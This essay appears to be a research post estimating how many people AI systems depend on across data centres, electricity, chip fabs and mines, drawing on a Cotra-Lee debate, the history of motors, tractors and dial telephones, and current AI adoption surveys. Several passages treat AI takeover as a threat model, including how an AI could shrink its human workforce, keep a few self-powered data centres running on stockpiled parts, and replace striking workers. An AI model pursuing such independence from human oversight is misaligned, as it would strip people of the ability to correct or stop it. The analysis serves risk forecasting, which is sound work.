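Few people work in a finished data centre. *Data Centers in Virginia*, a study by the state legislature's audit commission (JLARC), cites operators as saying that a typical building of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers. That is one for every 5,000 square feet, compared with one for every 650 in some distribution centres. About half of the 50 are employees, such as engineers and data technicians, and the rest are contractors, such as electricians, pipefitters and security guards. Virginia's roughly 340 data centre buildings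 use as much electricity as 2 million homes, but JLARC estimated that just over 8,000 people worked in them full time in the 2023 financial year.

Northern Virginia has about 80% of Virginia's data centres and 13% of the capacity that operators report worldwide. If other places had similar staffing, about 50,000 people could run all the world's reported data centres (80% of Virginia's 8,000 data centre workers, divided by 0.13). This crude estimate probably misses some engineers, since Revelio Labs' *Not all data centers are created equal* notes that engineers at the largest operators can work from headquarters or from home.

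The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, published a much larger estimate in *The people challenge* (Ascierto, Brown and colleagues, 2021), which counts everyone who designs, builds or operates a data centre. Bisnow, a property news site, gives the figures as 2 million full-time workers in 2019 and a forecast of 2.3 million by 2025. Construction explains part of the gap. At the busiest point, about 1,500 people work on a Virginia site, thirty times as many as a typical building needs once it is open. An AI population would need builders only if it wanted to grow rather than just keep running.

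Software already does much of the work inside a data center. Administrators have long managed hundreds or thousands of servers from their desks, according to Data Center Dynamics. The cooling equipment runs unattended and alerts an engineer when it needs maintenance. People mainly come in to change hardware.

Operators have talked for years about "lights-out" data centres, which would run with nobody inside. Data Center Knowledge's *Beyond lights out* reports that the Uptime Institute still recommends keeping one or two qualified people on site at all times in its higher grades of facility. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each, so the recommended minimum is between four and nine employees. As of 2024, most data centres still relied on people on site. The exceptions the article lists are mostly small, remote facilities, plus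 an underwater trial by Microsoft. Operators could perhaps run a building with far fewer than 50 people, but they have found it much harder to run one without any staff.

### Repairs and spare parts

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on building its Llama 3 models, gives somewhat dated figures on how often AI hardware fails. Meta trained the largest model on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. In 54 days, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of these interruptions. Yet Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times, because software handled the rest.

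Software can move work away from a broken server, but it cannot replace the broken part. GPU problems caused 58.7% of the unexpected interruptions, or about 246. If each had permanently disabled a different GPU, Meta would have lost 1.5% of its GPUs in 54 days, a rate of about 10% a year. The real loss might be smaller, because restarting a machine clears some faults, or larger, because one bad GPU can put a whole server out of use. An unattended data centre that still had power and cooling would therefore probably lose computing capacity over months or years, unless something more important than a GPU broke first.

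ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has automated more of the recovery process. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps spare machines ready and removes a whole group of suspect machines if it cannot find the fault quickly. One three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time on useful training. This method works well as long as someone keeps supplying good machines. Some faults are also hard to find, and ByteDance's engineers once needed more than eight hours of testing to identify machines whose GPUs were making mistakes without reporting errors.

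Other companies still leave most of the work of diagnosing failures to people. *L4* (2025) studied training jobs that used an average of 941 AI chips and found that 89.9% of failures required someone to go through the logs in detail. But this is desk work, and AI could learn to do it long before robots could replace a power supply.

The electrical and cooling systems wear out too. JLARC notes that a data centre has hundreds of components that people must replace as they break. An AI system could stockpile spares, but it would still need people to fit them. Once the spares ran out, it would also need the factories that make pumps, fans and transformers, and those factories' own suppliers.

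### Electricity and fuel

Supplying electricity takes far more people than running data centres. According to Balkan Green Energy News' *IEA, Employment in the energy sector is growing twice as fast*, 22.6 million people generate, transmit, distribute and store electricity. Fuel supply employs somewhat fewer. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counted 76 million energy workers in 2024, about 2% of the world's workforce. That total is too broad here because, as the International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Employment 2025* explains, it includes people who make vehicles or improve energy efficiency.

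Software already makes many of the small adjustments that keep electricity supply and demand in balance. People in control rooms watch the system and decide what to do when a line or power station fails, and crews go out to repair it. The IEA finds that more than half of energy workers have applied technical jobs, such as electrician, pipefitter or power-line worker, compared with a quarter in the wider economy. Energy companies use AI to speed up permits, improve safety and train staff, but according to the IEA, these uses do little to reduce the need for people in construction, operations and maintenance.

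How long the power would last without these workers depends on where it comes from. A coal-fired station needs regular deliveries of coal. Solar panels and dams need no fuel, but if a storm brings down the line to the data centre, the line stays down until someone repairs it. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries could do without most of the grid, though it would have more equipment to maintain.

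Most of the 22.6 million electricity workers serve homes, offices and factories rather than AI. If data centres used 2% of the world's electricity, their proportional share of the workforce would be about 450,000 people. But an AI system could not keep those 450,000 and dismiss everyone else, because a power station cannot run on 2% of its staff, and a crew that repairs a transmission line repairs it for every customer. It could, however, abandon most of the world's grid and keep only the parts near its data centres. The smallest workforce that could keep AI powered depends on how much of the grid could be abandoned, and neither Cotra nor Lee tried to estimate this.

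### Chip factories and tacit knowledge

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year* reports that the company has more than 90,000 employees. Many of them make chips for phones and cars, or develop future manufacturing processes that an AI system could do without if today's chips were good enough.

Chip factories are already among the most automated in the world. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC describes machinery that carries wafers around the factory, AI that helps schedule the equipment, and computer vision that inspects wafers for defects. It is also introducing robots. Lee assumes that machines already do most of the routine work in a chip factory, and that people are there largely to fix the machines when needed.

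A fab also needs a constant flow of materials. TSMC lists five major suppliers in each of five categories: raw wafers, chemicals, lithographic materials, gases, and polishing supplies. These 25 companies have their own employees and suppliers, as do the firms that build the lithography machines. TSMC's 90,000 employees are only some of the people needed to make its chips.

Lee is more concerned about what these people know. In his debate with Cotra, he imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a particular problem on a particular machine. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down.

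Cotra replied that companies would train AI systems to do this work because automating it would be profitable, so the systems would acquire the knowledge while the workers were still there. She also said AI might become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve through trial and error.

TSMC's report offers some support to both sides. TSMC registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, which suggests that textbooks leave out a huge amount of knowledge about chip making. But somebody has to describe a secret to register it. TSMC is also turning its staff's experience into standard software procedures and combining expert knowledge with generative AI to find faults. An AI system with access to these records would start with much more knowledge than the survivors in Lee's example. It would still lack whatever engineers had never thought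 to record. TSMC itself does not rely on documents alone, and sends experts to its suppliers' factories to train people in person.

Cotra and Lee also disagreed about how much companies would gain from automating fabs. Lee said that replacing the staff would save wages but might not make the machines run faster. Cotra replied that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, so there will be strong pressure to build new fabs. Their moderator added that the United States lacks trained people to work in them. Lee agreed that new fabs would be profitable. But if the main obstacle is that Taiwanese know-how is hard to transfer, robots that do routine tasks will not remove it.

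### Mines, transport and everything else

It is harder to tell which jobs AI depends on further down the supply chain, because miners, lorry drivers and port workers supply chip factories and power stations but also the rest of the economy. Machines do most of the digging and lifting, though people operate and repair most of them. If a mine closed, a data centre might not be affected for months or years, because factories hold stocks of materials and existing equipment would keep working.

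Lee stressed that these jobs are spread all over the world. An AI system could not gather its essential workers in one city, because it would need people at each mine and along each cable route. Even if a robot did 99% of a job, someone would have to be nearby for the other 1%.

The moderator, Clara Collier, suggested that companies might have less reason to automate distant parts of the supply chain than to automate chip making. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots could learn many different jobs, so a company would not have to design a new machine for every obscure task in every mine.

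The available figures for the chain overlap, and none of them counts only the people AI needs:

| Group | People | Difference from the number AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors in Virginia's data centres (JLARC) | Over 8,000 | Covers one state and all kinds of computing |
| TSMC's employees (TaiwanPlus) | Over 90,000 | Covers all kinds of chips, but only one company |
| People who design, build and run data centres (Bisnow) | 2.3 million | A forecast for 2025, made in 2021, that is not limited to AI |
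| Electricity workers (Balkan Green Energy News) | 22.6 million | Most serve other customers |
| All energy workers (IEA) | 76 million | Includes car makers and people who insulate buildings |

Cotra's guess of tens of millions of people is plausible if AI needs the world's power grids, mines and factories more or less as they are, but much too high if it needs only enough of them to supply its own data centres.

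### The people behind the workers

Everyone in the table works directly on something that AI might use. These workers also need food, housing, medical care and, eventually, replacements. According to JLARC, data-centre companies in Virginia had about 4,400 operations employees, or over 8,000 workers including full-time contractors. An economic model that also included suppliers and the businesses where workers spend their wages gave a total of 15,000. That total still leaves out people in other states and countries, such as those who build the servers.

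A simple calculation shows what this could mean for the whole chain. Let D be the number of direct workers, and let s be the share of all work that goes into keeping workers alive, healthy and trained. The support workers need support too, so the total number of workers is

D ÷ (1 − s).

If AI needs 20 million direct workers, the total workforce is 40 million when support takes up half of all work and 100 million when it takes up 80%. Counting children and retired people would roughly double either total, since the IEA's figures imply that fewer than half of the world's people have jobs. Nobody knows what share of work would go to support in a society that provided only what AI needed, but some would, because people would still need food.

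Losing support workers, such as teachers, would affect AI systems more slowly. Some data centres might fail within days if every electrician stopped work, whereas closing every school would have no effect on them for years, until there were too few electricians. The energy industry already has this problem, and the IEA expects two-thirds of the industry's hires between now and 2035 to replace retiring workers. An AI ruler that kept only today's engineers would run short of them within a few decades, unless robots had taken over by then.

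Support workers matter for question (a), whether AI could kill everyone and survive. They matter much less for question (b), whether AI could take power that people cannot recover, because workers such as teachers cannot switch AI systems off, even though AI might need them in the long run.

### Could a few thousand people be enough?

Cotra asked Lee about an intermediate stage in which AI directs unskilled workers through earpieces and watches their work through head-mounted cameras. Such a system would not need human specialists, because the AI would have their knowledge. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way. TSMC's staff already use smart wearables to work with colleagues elsewhere, but those colleagues are people, not AI.

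If AI instructed workers through earpieces, it would need less skill from them before it needed fewer of them. This would weaken the workers' position, since an experienced technician who walks out today is hard to replace. If anyone with steady hands could do the job by following instructions, AI could depend on millions of workers without depending on any particular one, because it could replace strikers with whoever needed the money.

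Cotra suggested that AI systems might need only a thousand people, but Lee thought they would need tens of millions. Cotra then explained that she was imagining millions of robots doing most of the physical work, with a few thousand people filling the gaps, as in an almost fully automated factory where someone still moves parts from one machine to another. Lee could not say whether the number would be in the millions or the hundreds of millions, but he thought that all the leftover tasks in the world's mines, forests and crawl spaces would need far more than a few thousand people.

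The number of people AI systems depend on is determined by both the size of the AI population and the level of automation. Suppose AI systems need 20 million people now. If machines did 99% of the work, AI systems would need 200,000 people at today's scale, or 2 million if AI production grew tenfold. Lee expects companies to follow roughly this path, automating 95–99% of a job, hiring a person for the rest and expanding production. Reducing the number to 2,000 at today's scale would require machines to do 99.99% of the work.

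An AI system could also reduce the number of people it depends on by shutting down most of its copies, keeping a few data centres with their own power supply, and using stored parts. A few hundred technicians might be enough to run them for some years. But it would then have far fewer copies, and Karnofsky's argument for an early takeover relies on hundreds of millions of them. It would also have to find a replacement for the rest of the supply chain before its chips and spare parts ran out. A few thousand people might therefore keep AI running during a takeover, but they could not yet sustain it permanently.

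### The two forecasts

Cotra thinks AI will probably be self-sufficient within ten years, and writes in Planned Obsolescence that it might happen within five. Lee's median is fifty years. Both forecasts are personal judgements, not based on a count of the jobs that machines would have to take over.

Cotra expects research to be automated first. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, she guesses that within a couple of years AI will be able to make at least slow progress in AI research by itself. A couple of years after that, AI might matter more to the research than people do, and within another year people would only slow it down. The resulting systems could probably learn physical skills from much less data than today's AI needs. Automating mines, chip factories and power stations would then mainly require building enough machines and putting AI in charge of them. If suppliers were slow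 to automate, she thinks AI companies could try to take over those parts of the supply chain.

Lee thinks building and deploying the machines would take much longer. Once engineers had a prototype robot that could do everything a person can, he would expect them to need another 10 to 20 years to produce the 100 million to a billion cheap, easily repaired robots he thinks might be needed. He doesn't think today's robots are close to that prototype, mainly because of their hands and how often they need repairs. He has learned from years of reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots that machines in the physical world usually take longer than people expect.

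Employment figures do not yet show that AI is becoming less dependent on people. The IEA reports that the number of energy workers grew by 5.4 million between 2019 and 2024. Under today's policies, it expects another 3.4 to 4.6 million by 2035, close to the date by which Cotra thinks AI will probably no longer need any energy workers. This is evidence that the decline has not begun, but it is weaker evidence about the next ten years. Employment can rise while each worker produces more, and Cotra's forecast depends on AI systems much more capable than those energy companies use now.

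Cotra and Lee agree on many of the signs to watch for, such as humanoid robots becoming cheaper, more reliable and more numerous. They disagree about specialised machines, such as robot arms bolted to a factory floor. If these took over more and more of the chain while humanoid robots remained rare, Cotra would count it as progress towards self-sufficiency. Lee would take it as a sign that people were still essential, because each machine would need someone to load, unload or repair it.

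## How fast earlier kinds of automation spread

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a capable prototype robot to mass production. That would be quick by the standards of earlier machines. Electric motors took more than thirty years to provide half the power in American factories. AT&T, the American telephone company, replaced its last local operators in 1978, almost ninety years after someone invented a machine that could do their job.

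### Factory motors

American factories began using electric motors in about 1884. Horsepower figures from Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, imply that motors provided about 5% of factory power in 1899, when only 3% of American homes had electric light. The economic historian Paul David (1990) therefore overstated how far dynamos had spread when he wrote, in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, that an observer in 1900 might have seen them "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Motors' share of factory power reached 25% in 1909, 39% in 1914, 55% in 1919 and 82% in 1929. These percentages are approximate, but the 1929 figure is close to the 78% that Devine (1983) gives.

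Steam power had shaped factory buildings. A single huge engine drove a whole production line through belts that all ran at the same speed, so owners built their factories on several floors around it, as History News Network explains in an account of David's argument. An owner who replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the belts gained little. Wengenroth (1993), in *How They Won the Market*, notes that electricity could hardly compete on energy costs where steam was already established, so it had to offer something that steam could not. Its eventual advantage was that a factory with a motor on each machine could arrange the machines in the order of the work, though this often required a new building. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the resulting jump in manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War.

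Factories also needed somewhere to buy electricity. In 1914 most motor capacity still ran on power that factories generated themselves, and by 1919 most of it ran on purchased power. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, links delays in adoption to a lack of transmission lines and finance. Manufacturers that electrified became more productive than those that did not, so the motors were already useful.

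### Tractors and horses

American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors, and to a lesser extent cars, replaced most of them. The number of tractors grew slowly at first and faster after 1940, and it passed half its 1960 level during the 1940s. Economists have often said that farmers adopted tractors too slowly. One estimated that for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but hadn't.

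Manuelli and Seshadri disagree in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014). They built a model in which farmers always choose the most profitable mix of horses, tractors, workers and land, and never have trouble borrowing money or learning to use a machine. When they fed in the actual prices, wages and improvements in tractor quality, the model reproduced the S-shaped curve. Wages mattered most, because farming with horses takes more labour. Farm wages were stagnant until about 1930, then fell by half in four years. They doubled between 1940 and 1950, which made horses expensive to use.

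A model that fits the data without assuming any obstacles to adoption shows that slow adoption can be sensible, though it does not prove that farmers faced none. Most early tractors had wheels set at a fixed width, which suited ploughing but made it hard to work between rows of growing crops. Olmstead and Rhode, in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture* (2001), found that many farms therefore kept both horses and tractors for a long time. They also treated tractors as replacements for worn-out capital, and concluded that the shift to tractors came much earlier than most historians had thought. A change looks slower if you count everything in use than if you count only new purchases.

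If wages matter as much for robots as they did for earlier kinds of automation, companies will automate expensive labour first. Parts of the AI production chain, including many mines, are in countries where labour is cheap, so they would probably be automated later.

### Dial telephones

Early telephone operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a switch that did this automatically, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting his calls. He offered it to the Bell System, later headed by AT&T. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Bell decided against it and did not reply. Bell's managers thought operators were more flexible than any machine and gave better service.

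Some small independent companies bought Strowger's system, mainly for rural exchanges that were hard to staff at night. AT&T ran its own trials in the early 1900s and concluded that automatic switching was neither much cheaper nor better. In 1917 it recommended the technology for large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70–80% fewer operators. It installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service reached 32% of the network by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but AT&T did not complete the conversion until 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California.

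Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, try to explain why AT&T was slow to automate telephone switching. The company had plenty of money, made its own equipment and knew a great deal about automatic switching. It also had a strong reason to automate, since by the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States and more than half its workers were operators.

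Operators were hard to replace because they did much more than plug in wires. They timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped confused callers. To do without them, AT&T needed new handsets, directories and accounting methods. It also had to rewire its exchanges and sometimes put up new buildings. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name, so AT&T added letters to the dial to let them dial the start of the name. Customers then had to learn to dial, and some were annoyed at doing the operator's work.

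These problems help explain the thirty years before 1919, but not the sixty years after it. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of the later delay to the size of exchanges. Manual switching gets harder as an exchange grows, because the number of possible connections rises much faster than the number of subscribers. With 45,000 subscribers, there are more than a billion. Automatic switching therefore saved a lot in big cities but very little in small towns. Congressional hearings in 1940 raised the prospect that telephone service would be fully mechanised "in a few years", but full mechanisation took another 38 years.

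### A fast case

Hybrid corn spread much faster. Manuelli and Seshadri calculate from Griliches's estimates that it took 4 to 12 years, depending on the area, to go from 10% to 90% of the crop. On a logistic curve, going from 10% to 50% takes half that time. Hybrid corn is a useful comparison even though it is not a machine because, as Feigenbaum and Gross point out, farmers could adopt it without changing much else.

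| Technology | Start | Half of the market | Years | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in US factories | 1884 | 1914–1919 | 30–35 | Buildings designed for steam; lack of power lines and finance |
| Tractors on US farms | 1910, when Manuelli and Seshadri's data begin | 1940s | 30–40 | Low wages; limited early tractors |
| Dial switching at AT&T | 1919, or 1889 if counted from the invention | 1930s | 11–21, or 41–51 | Operators' many other tasks; small savings in small towns |
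| Hybrid corn in parts of the US | When it reached 10% of the crop | Varies by area | 2–6 | Seed had to suit the local climate and soil |

The three slow cases are not unusual. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a survey of 265 innovations, most of which took between 15 and 30 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption. Diesel locomotives took 25 years and steam locomotives took 54.

A machine can be as simple to adopt as new seed if its task is separate from everything else. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of robots that check supermarket shelves for missing goods. A robot waiter is much harder to introduce because it must take orders, clear tables and bring the bill at the right moments, or the restaurant must find another way to do those things. Humanoid robots are partly an attempt to avoid this problem. A robot that could do everything the previous worker did, with the same tools and in the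 same building, would spread more like hybrid corn than like dial switching. If it could do only 90% of the job, its owner would still face the kind of reorganisation that delayed AT&T.

### How long technologies take to reach other countries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

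Records often begin too late to show when a technology arrived in a country, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew. In their model, use rises steeply just after the technology arrives and then settles into a steadier trend. If growth is slowing faster in one country than in another, after allowing for differences in income, the technology probably arrived there more recently. In a 2008 draft of their paper, they estimate that steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Those dates are 25 to 171 years after the first American steamboat patent in 1788.

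The method gave usable results for only about two-thirds of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology for which the draft has enough data. For most of the rest, the results implied that the country had adopted the technology more than ten years before anyone invented it.

The lags between a technology's invention and its arrival in different countries have become much shorter. In the draft, a technology invented ten years after another had a lag 4.3 years shorter on average. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The lags began to shrink long before computers, so digital technology cannot be the only reason.

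Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, have since extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Among the newer technologies, the lag is 6 years for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks, but 37 for electric cars and 56 for solar power. Part of this gap comes from the choice of starting dates, since they date 4G from its commercial launch in 2009 but solar power from the first silicon cell in 1954. Even so, robots won't necessarily spread as fast as mobile networks just because both are modern. AI software can use computers and networks that people already own, whereas somebody has to build and deliver every robot.

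The 45-year average measures how long a technology took to arrive in a country, not how long it took to spread through that country's economy. The average includes many poor countries that received technologies late. The United States, where much of the AI industry is based, has usually been among the first to adopt them.

### Why it can pay to wait

Old equipment can be worth keeping even when something better is on sale. Suppose a steam engine costs $10,000 a year to run. Electric motors would cost $7,000 a year to run, but $40,000 to buy, or $4,000 a year over ten years. Switching would raise the owner's yearly cost from $10,000 to $11,000, so he keeps the engine. Someone building a new factory has to buy one or the other. If a new steam engine costs $30,000, or $3,000 a year over ten years, steam would cost $13,000 a year and motors $11,000, so he buys the motors. Motors will therefore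 spread mainly as people build new factories and old engines wear out.

Manuelli and Seshadri's model also puts a price on buying just before machines get cheaper. Leaving out interest and running costs, the cost of using a machine for a year is

price today − resale value a year from now.

A company might pay $100,000 for a robot that loses 10% of its value each year through wear and saves $20,000 a year in wages. If the price of new robots stays the same, the company could sell the robot for $90,000 after a year, so a year's use costs $10,000 and the robot is a good buy. But if new robots will cost only $75,000 next year, the used one will be worth $67,500. A year's use then costs $32,500, and it is better to wait. If the price keeps falling by a quarter each year, buying will first make sense in two years, when a year's use will cost about $18,300.

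Rapid progress in robotics could therefore slow purchases for a while, but waiting is attractive only while the savings are modest. If wages doubled, the robot would save $40,000 a year and the firm should buy it today, even though it will soon be cheaper. AI companies that badly need more chips or power might value a robot's work far above the wage it saves. A year's delay could cost them much more than they would save by waiting for a lower price.

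### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a technology cannot spread faster than people and institutions can change, and they give the electrification of factories as an example.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 exchange with Cotra, Narayanan argued that the outside world limits the speed of AI development as well as adoption. A system that books flights or drives a car has to learn from unusual cases, and it will meet many of them only when organisations use it for real work. Collecting that experience takes time, and people are reluctant to be test subjects, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

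Cotra replied that AI might learn most of what it needs from games, computer code and simulations. After enormous amounts of this practice, a system might need only 10,000 real-world examples to learn a job, rather than 10 million. Narayanan agreed that this would be strong evidence against his view. He said he would be convinced if developers trained an AI to do a practical task, such as driving or planning a wedding, almost entirely in the laboratory. A general-purpose assistant that worked well without special preparation would also change his mind considerably.

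They also disagreed about which part of the process matters. Cotra accepted that replacing every worker would take a long time, because the most cautious users in fields like medicine and law would delay it. She was more worried about where the first explosive consequences might appear. AI companies could put most of their effort into using AI to improve AI and computer hardware, and release only enough products to keep investors interested. The public would then see little change until the systems were already very capable. Narayanan thought this unlikely, because he believes much of the learning has to happen through use. But he said his views would change substantially if AI companies were letting their own systems lead teams and move large sums of money.

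### Machines that could help install themselves

People had to redesign farms for tractors and work out how to put exchange names on telephone dials. They were slow partly because few of them understood the new machines. AI might do much of this kind of work itself. A capable system could redesign a factory, write the control software, train the staff and answer their questions at any hour. If it learned something in one factory, every copy could use it in other factories.

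AT&T's long list of changes gives a rough idea of how much AI could help. AI could have designed the new numbering system, compared costs for each exchange and written the instructions for customers, perhaps in weeks. It would still have needed workers or robots to rewire the exchanges and put up the buildings, and regulators' approval to change telephone prices. AI would therefore have shortened the thirty years before Norfolk much more than the sixty years after it, when the main problem was that switching to dial did not pay in small towns. Better engineering might have made small exchanges cheaper to convert, but many would still have had to wait.

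Earlier automation was also delayed because the first machines were often poor. Farmers and telephone companies either bought them anyway or waited for better ones. In Cotra's scenario, AI companies would improve robots in private until they worked well, so customers would have less reason to wait for the next model. This requires that robots can become reliable without years of work in ordinary homes and factories, which Narayanan doubts.

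### Early and late users

The histories are good evidence that a working prototype won't necessarily spread quickly, even if it is profitable for some users. They are much weaker evidence about how long AI would take to spread, because none of the earlier machines could do most of what a person does. In an extreme example of projecting from the past, an MIT Technology Review article argued that machines have displaced jobs at a slow and fairly constant rate despite exponential growth in computing power, because some jobs need vastly more computing power than others. It cited an estimate of two to four centuries before ordinary robots do almost all jobs. That estimate would be far too long if a single kind of robot could learn thousands of jobs at about the same time.

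Researchers also tend to study companies and farmers who were trying to make a profit. A government that feared losing a war would not wait for its old equipment to wear out, and governments have converted factories much faster in wartime. An AI system trying to become independent of people might use robots even if they lost money.

Early users matter most for question (b), whether AI could take power that people cannot recover. An AI system might need only a few armies, ministries or large companies to automate, and large organisations often adopt machines first. AT&T began with cities, and Olmstead and Rhode found that larger farms were more likely to adopt tractors. National averages could therefore look reassuringly low even if the organisations that matter most had already automated far more.

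Late adopters also matter for question (a), whether AI could kill everyone and survive, because one mine or repair crew that still needed people could eventually stop the rest of the supply chain. AT&T took 21 years to automate the first 60% of its network and 38 years to automate the rest. AI might not face such a long delay, because AT&T had to serve small towns, while an AI system could abandon any place it did not need. But it could not abandon a remote mine that was expensive to automate unless it could get the same material elsewhere.

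## How fast firms are adopting AI software

AI software needs far less rebuilding than electric motors did, but it is hard to tell how fast firms are adopting it. Published adoption figures range from about a fifth to nine-tenths, largely because they measure different things.

Some figures measure how many people have tried AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Other figures measure how many firms use AI somewhere in their business. Almost none measure how often AI acts without a person's approval, for example by paying a supplier or changing a live computer system.

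Only AI that acts without approval has anything like control. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract still decides what to do with the summary, and she could go back to reading contracts herself. Wide use doesn't by itself give AI control, because people could still make all the important decisions in a country with AI in every office. AI could also make some of the most important decisions in a country that uses very little of it.

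### The Census Bureau's survey

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of employers whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms said at the beginning of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and about 9% were using it by the end of June.

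On 17 November 2025 the bureau broadened the question to cover AI used in any business function. A furniture maker that used AI only to write job adverts would probably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. About 18% of firms said yes at the end of 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Dror Poleg, who charts the survey, warns against reading the jump in yes answers between the old question and the new one as pure growth in adoption.

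The old and new questions, taken separately, both show growth in AI use. On the old question, Allen found that the share of firms using AI rose by 68% in the year to September 2025. On the new question, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 17% to 20% between December and early May. TechInformed, reporting on a government working paper, puts it at just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis gave 22% in August, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*.

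When the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, the ratio of users to non-users grew from 0.22 to 0.28. If that ratio kept growing at the same rate, as it does on a logistic curve, half of US firms would use AI by about the end of 2029 and nine-tenths by about 2035. These dates are rough, because a true starting figure of 17% or 19% would move the date for half of firms to early 2029 or early 2031. Even on the latest of these dates, AI would have spread quickly compared with motors or tractors, but a firm may count as a user if just one employee uses a chatbot.

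Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. In the third quarter of 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI six months later, and the actual share was slightly higher. These forecasts cover only six months, so they are weak evidence about adoption in the 2030s.

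The share of firms also understates how many people work somewhere that uses AI, because large firms adopt more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. Allen cites a survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. Some probably use it without their employer counting it.

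### Agents and profits

McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, gets much higher figures. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people online in May and June 2026, and more than a third worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion. Most American firms are far smaller, so the survey is more useful for showing how large companies use AI than for estimating how many companies use it.

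It also covered agents, defined as AI systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a job by themselves. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share "scaling" agents (using them beyond trials) in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among smaller ones it stayed at 22%. Agents were concentrated in office work. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists shares of 12% in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

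In the survey, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to operating profit, about the same as in 2025, even though 80% said it had made them personally more productive. Tinkoff and colleagues single out the 6% of respondents whose organisations owed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and had seen "significant" value from it. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned how some of their work was done, compared with a quarter of the rest. Successful firms may have more time and money for redesign, but the pattern resembles that of the factories that gained little from electricity until they rearranged their machines.

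Managers have also overestimated how quickly AI would replace staff. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. A year later, 14% said it had. Even so, the share expecting cuts within a year has risen to 39%.

A company that has scaled AI agents may still require a person to approve every important action the agents take. McKinsey's definition does not distinguish between an agent that drafts a refund and one that sends the money.

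### Handing over whole tasks

Records of how people use AI are a little more informative about delegation. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index*, which sorts conversations with the company's Claude models by type, reported that the share in which users delegated a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%. But Anthropic (2026) found that in February 2026 collaborative use, in which the AI works alongside the user, had increased slightly, both in its chat product and in traffic from other companies' software.

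People who want to delegate long tasks may be moving from chat to tools made for that purpose. If so, the chat figures would miss some delegation. Anthropic has since begun to publish separate results for chat and for Cowork, its agent for office tasks (Anthropic 2026, June report).

Delegating work in this way still falls short of giving AI control, because someone who asks for a finished spreadsheet can check it before using it, and often has to. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

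### Much more code, slightly more software

If checking takes up much of a job, faster AI may produce far more work without producing many more finished products. The best evidence comes from programming, where AI tools are most advanced. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work alone until a task is done.

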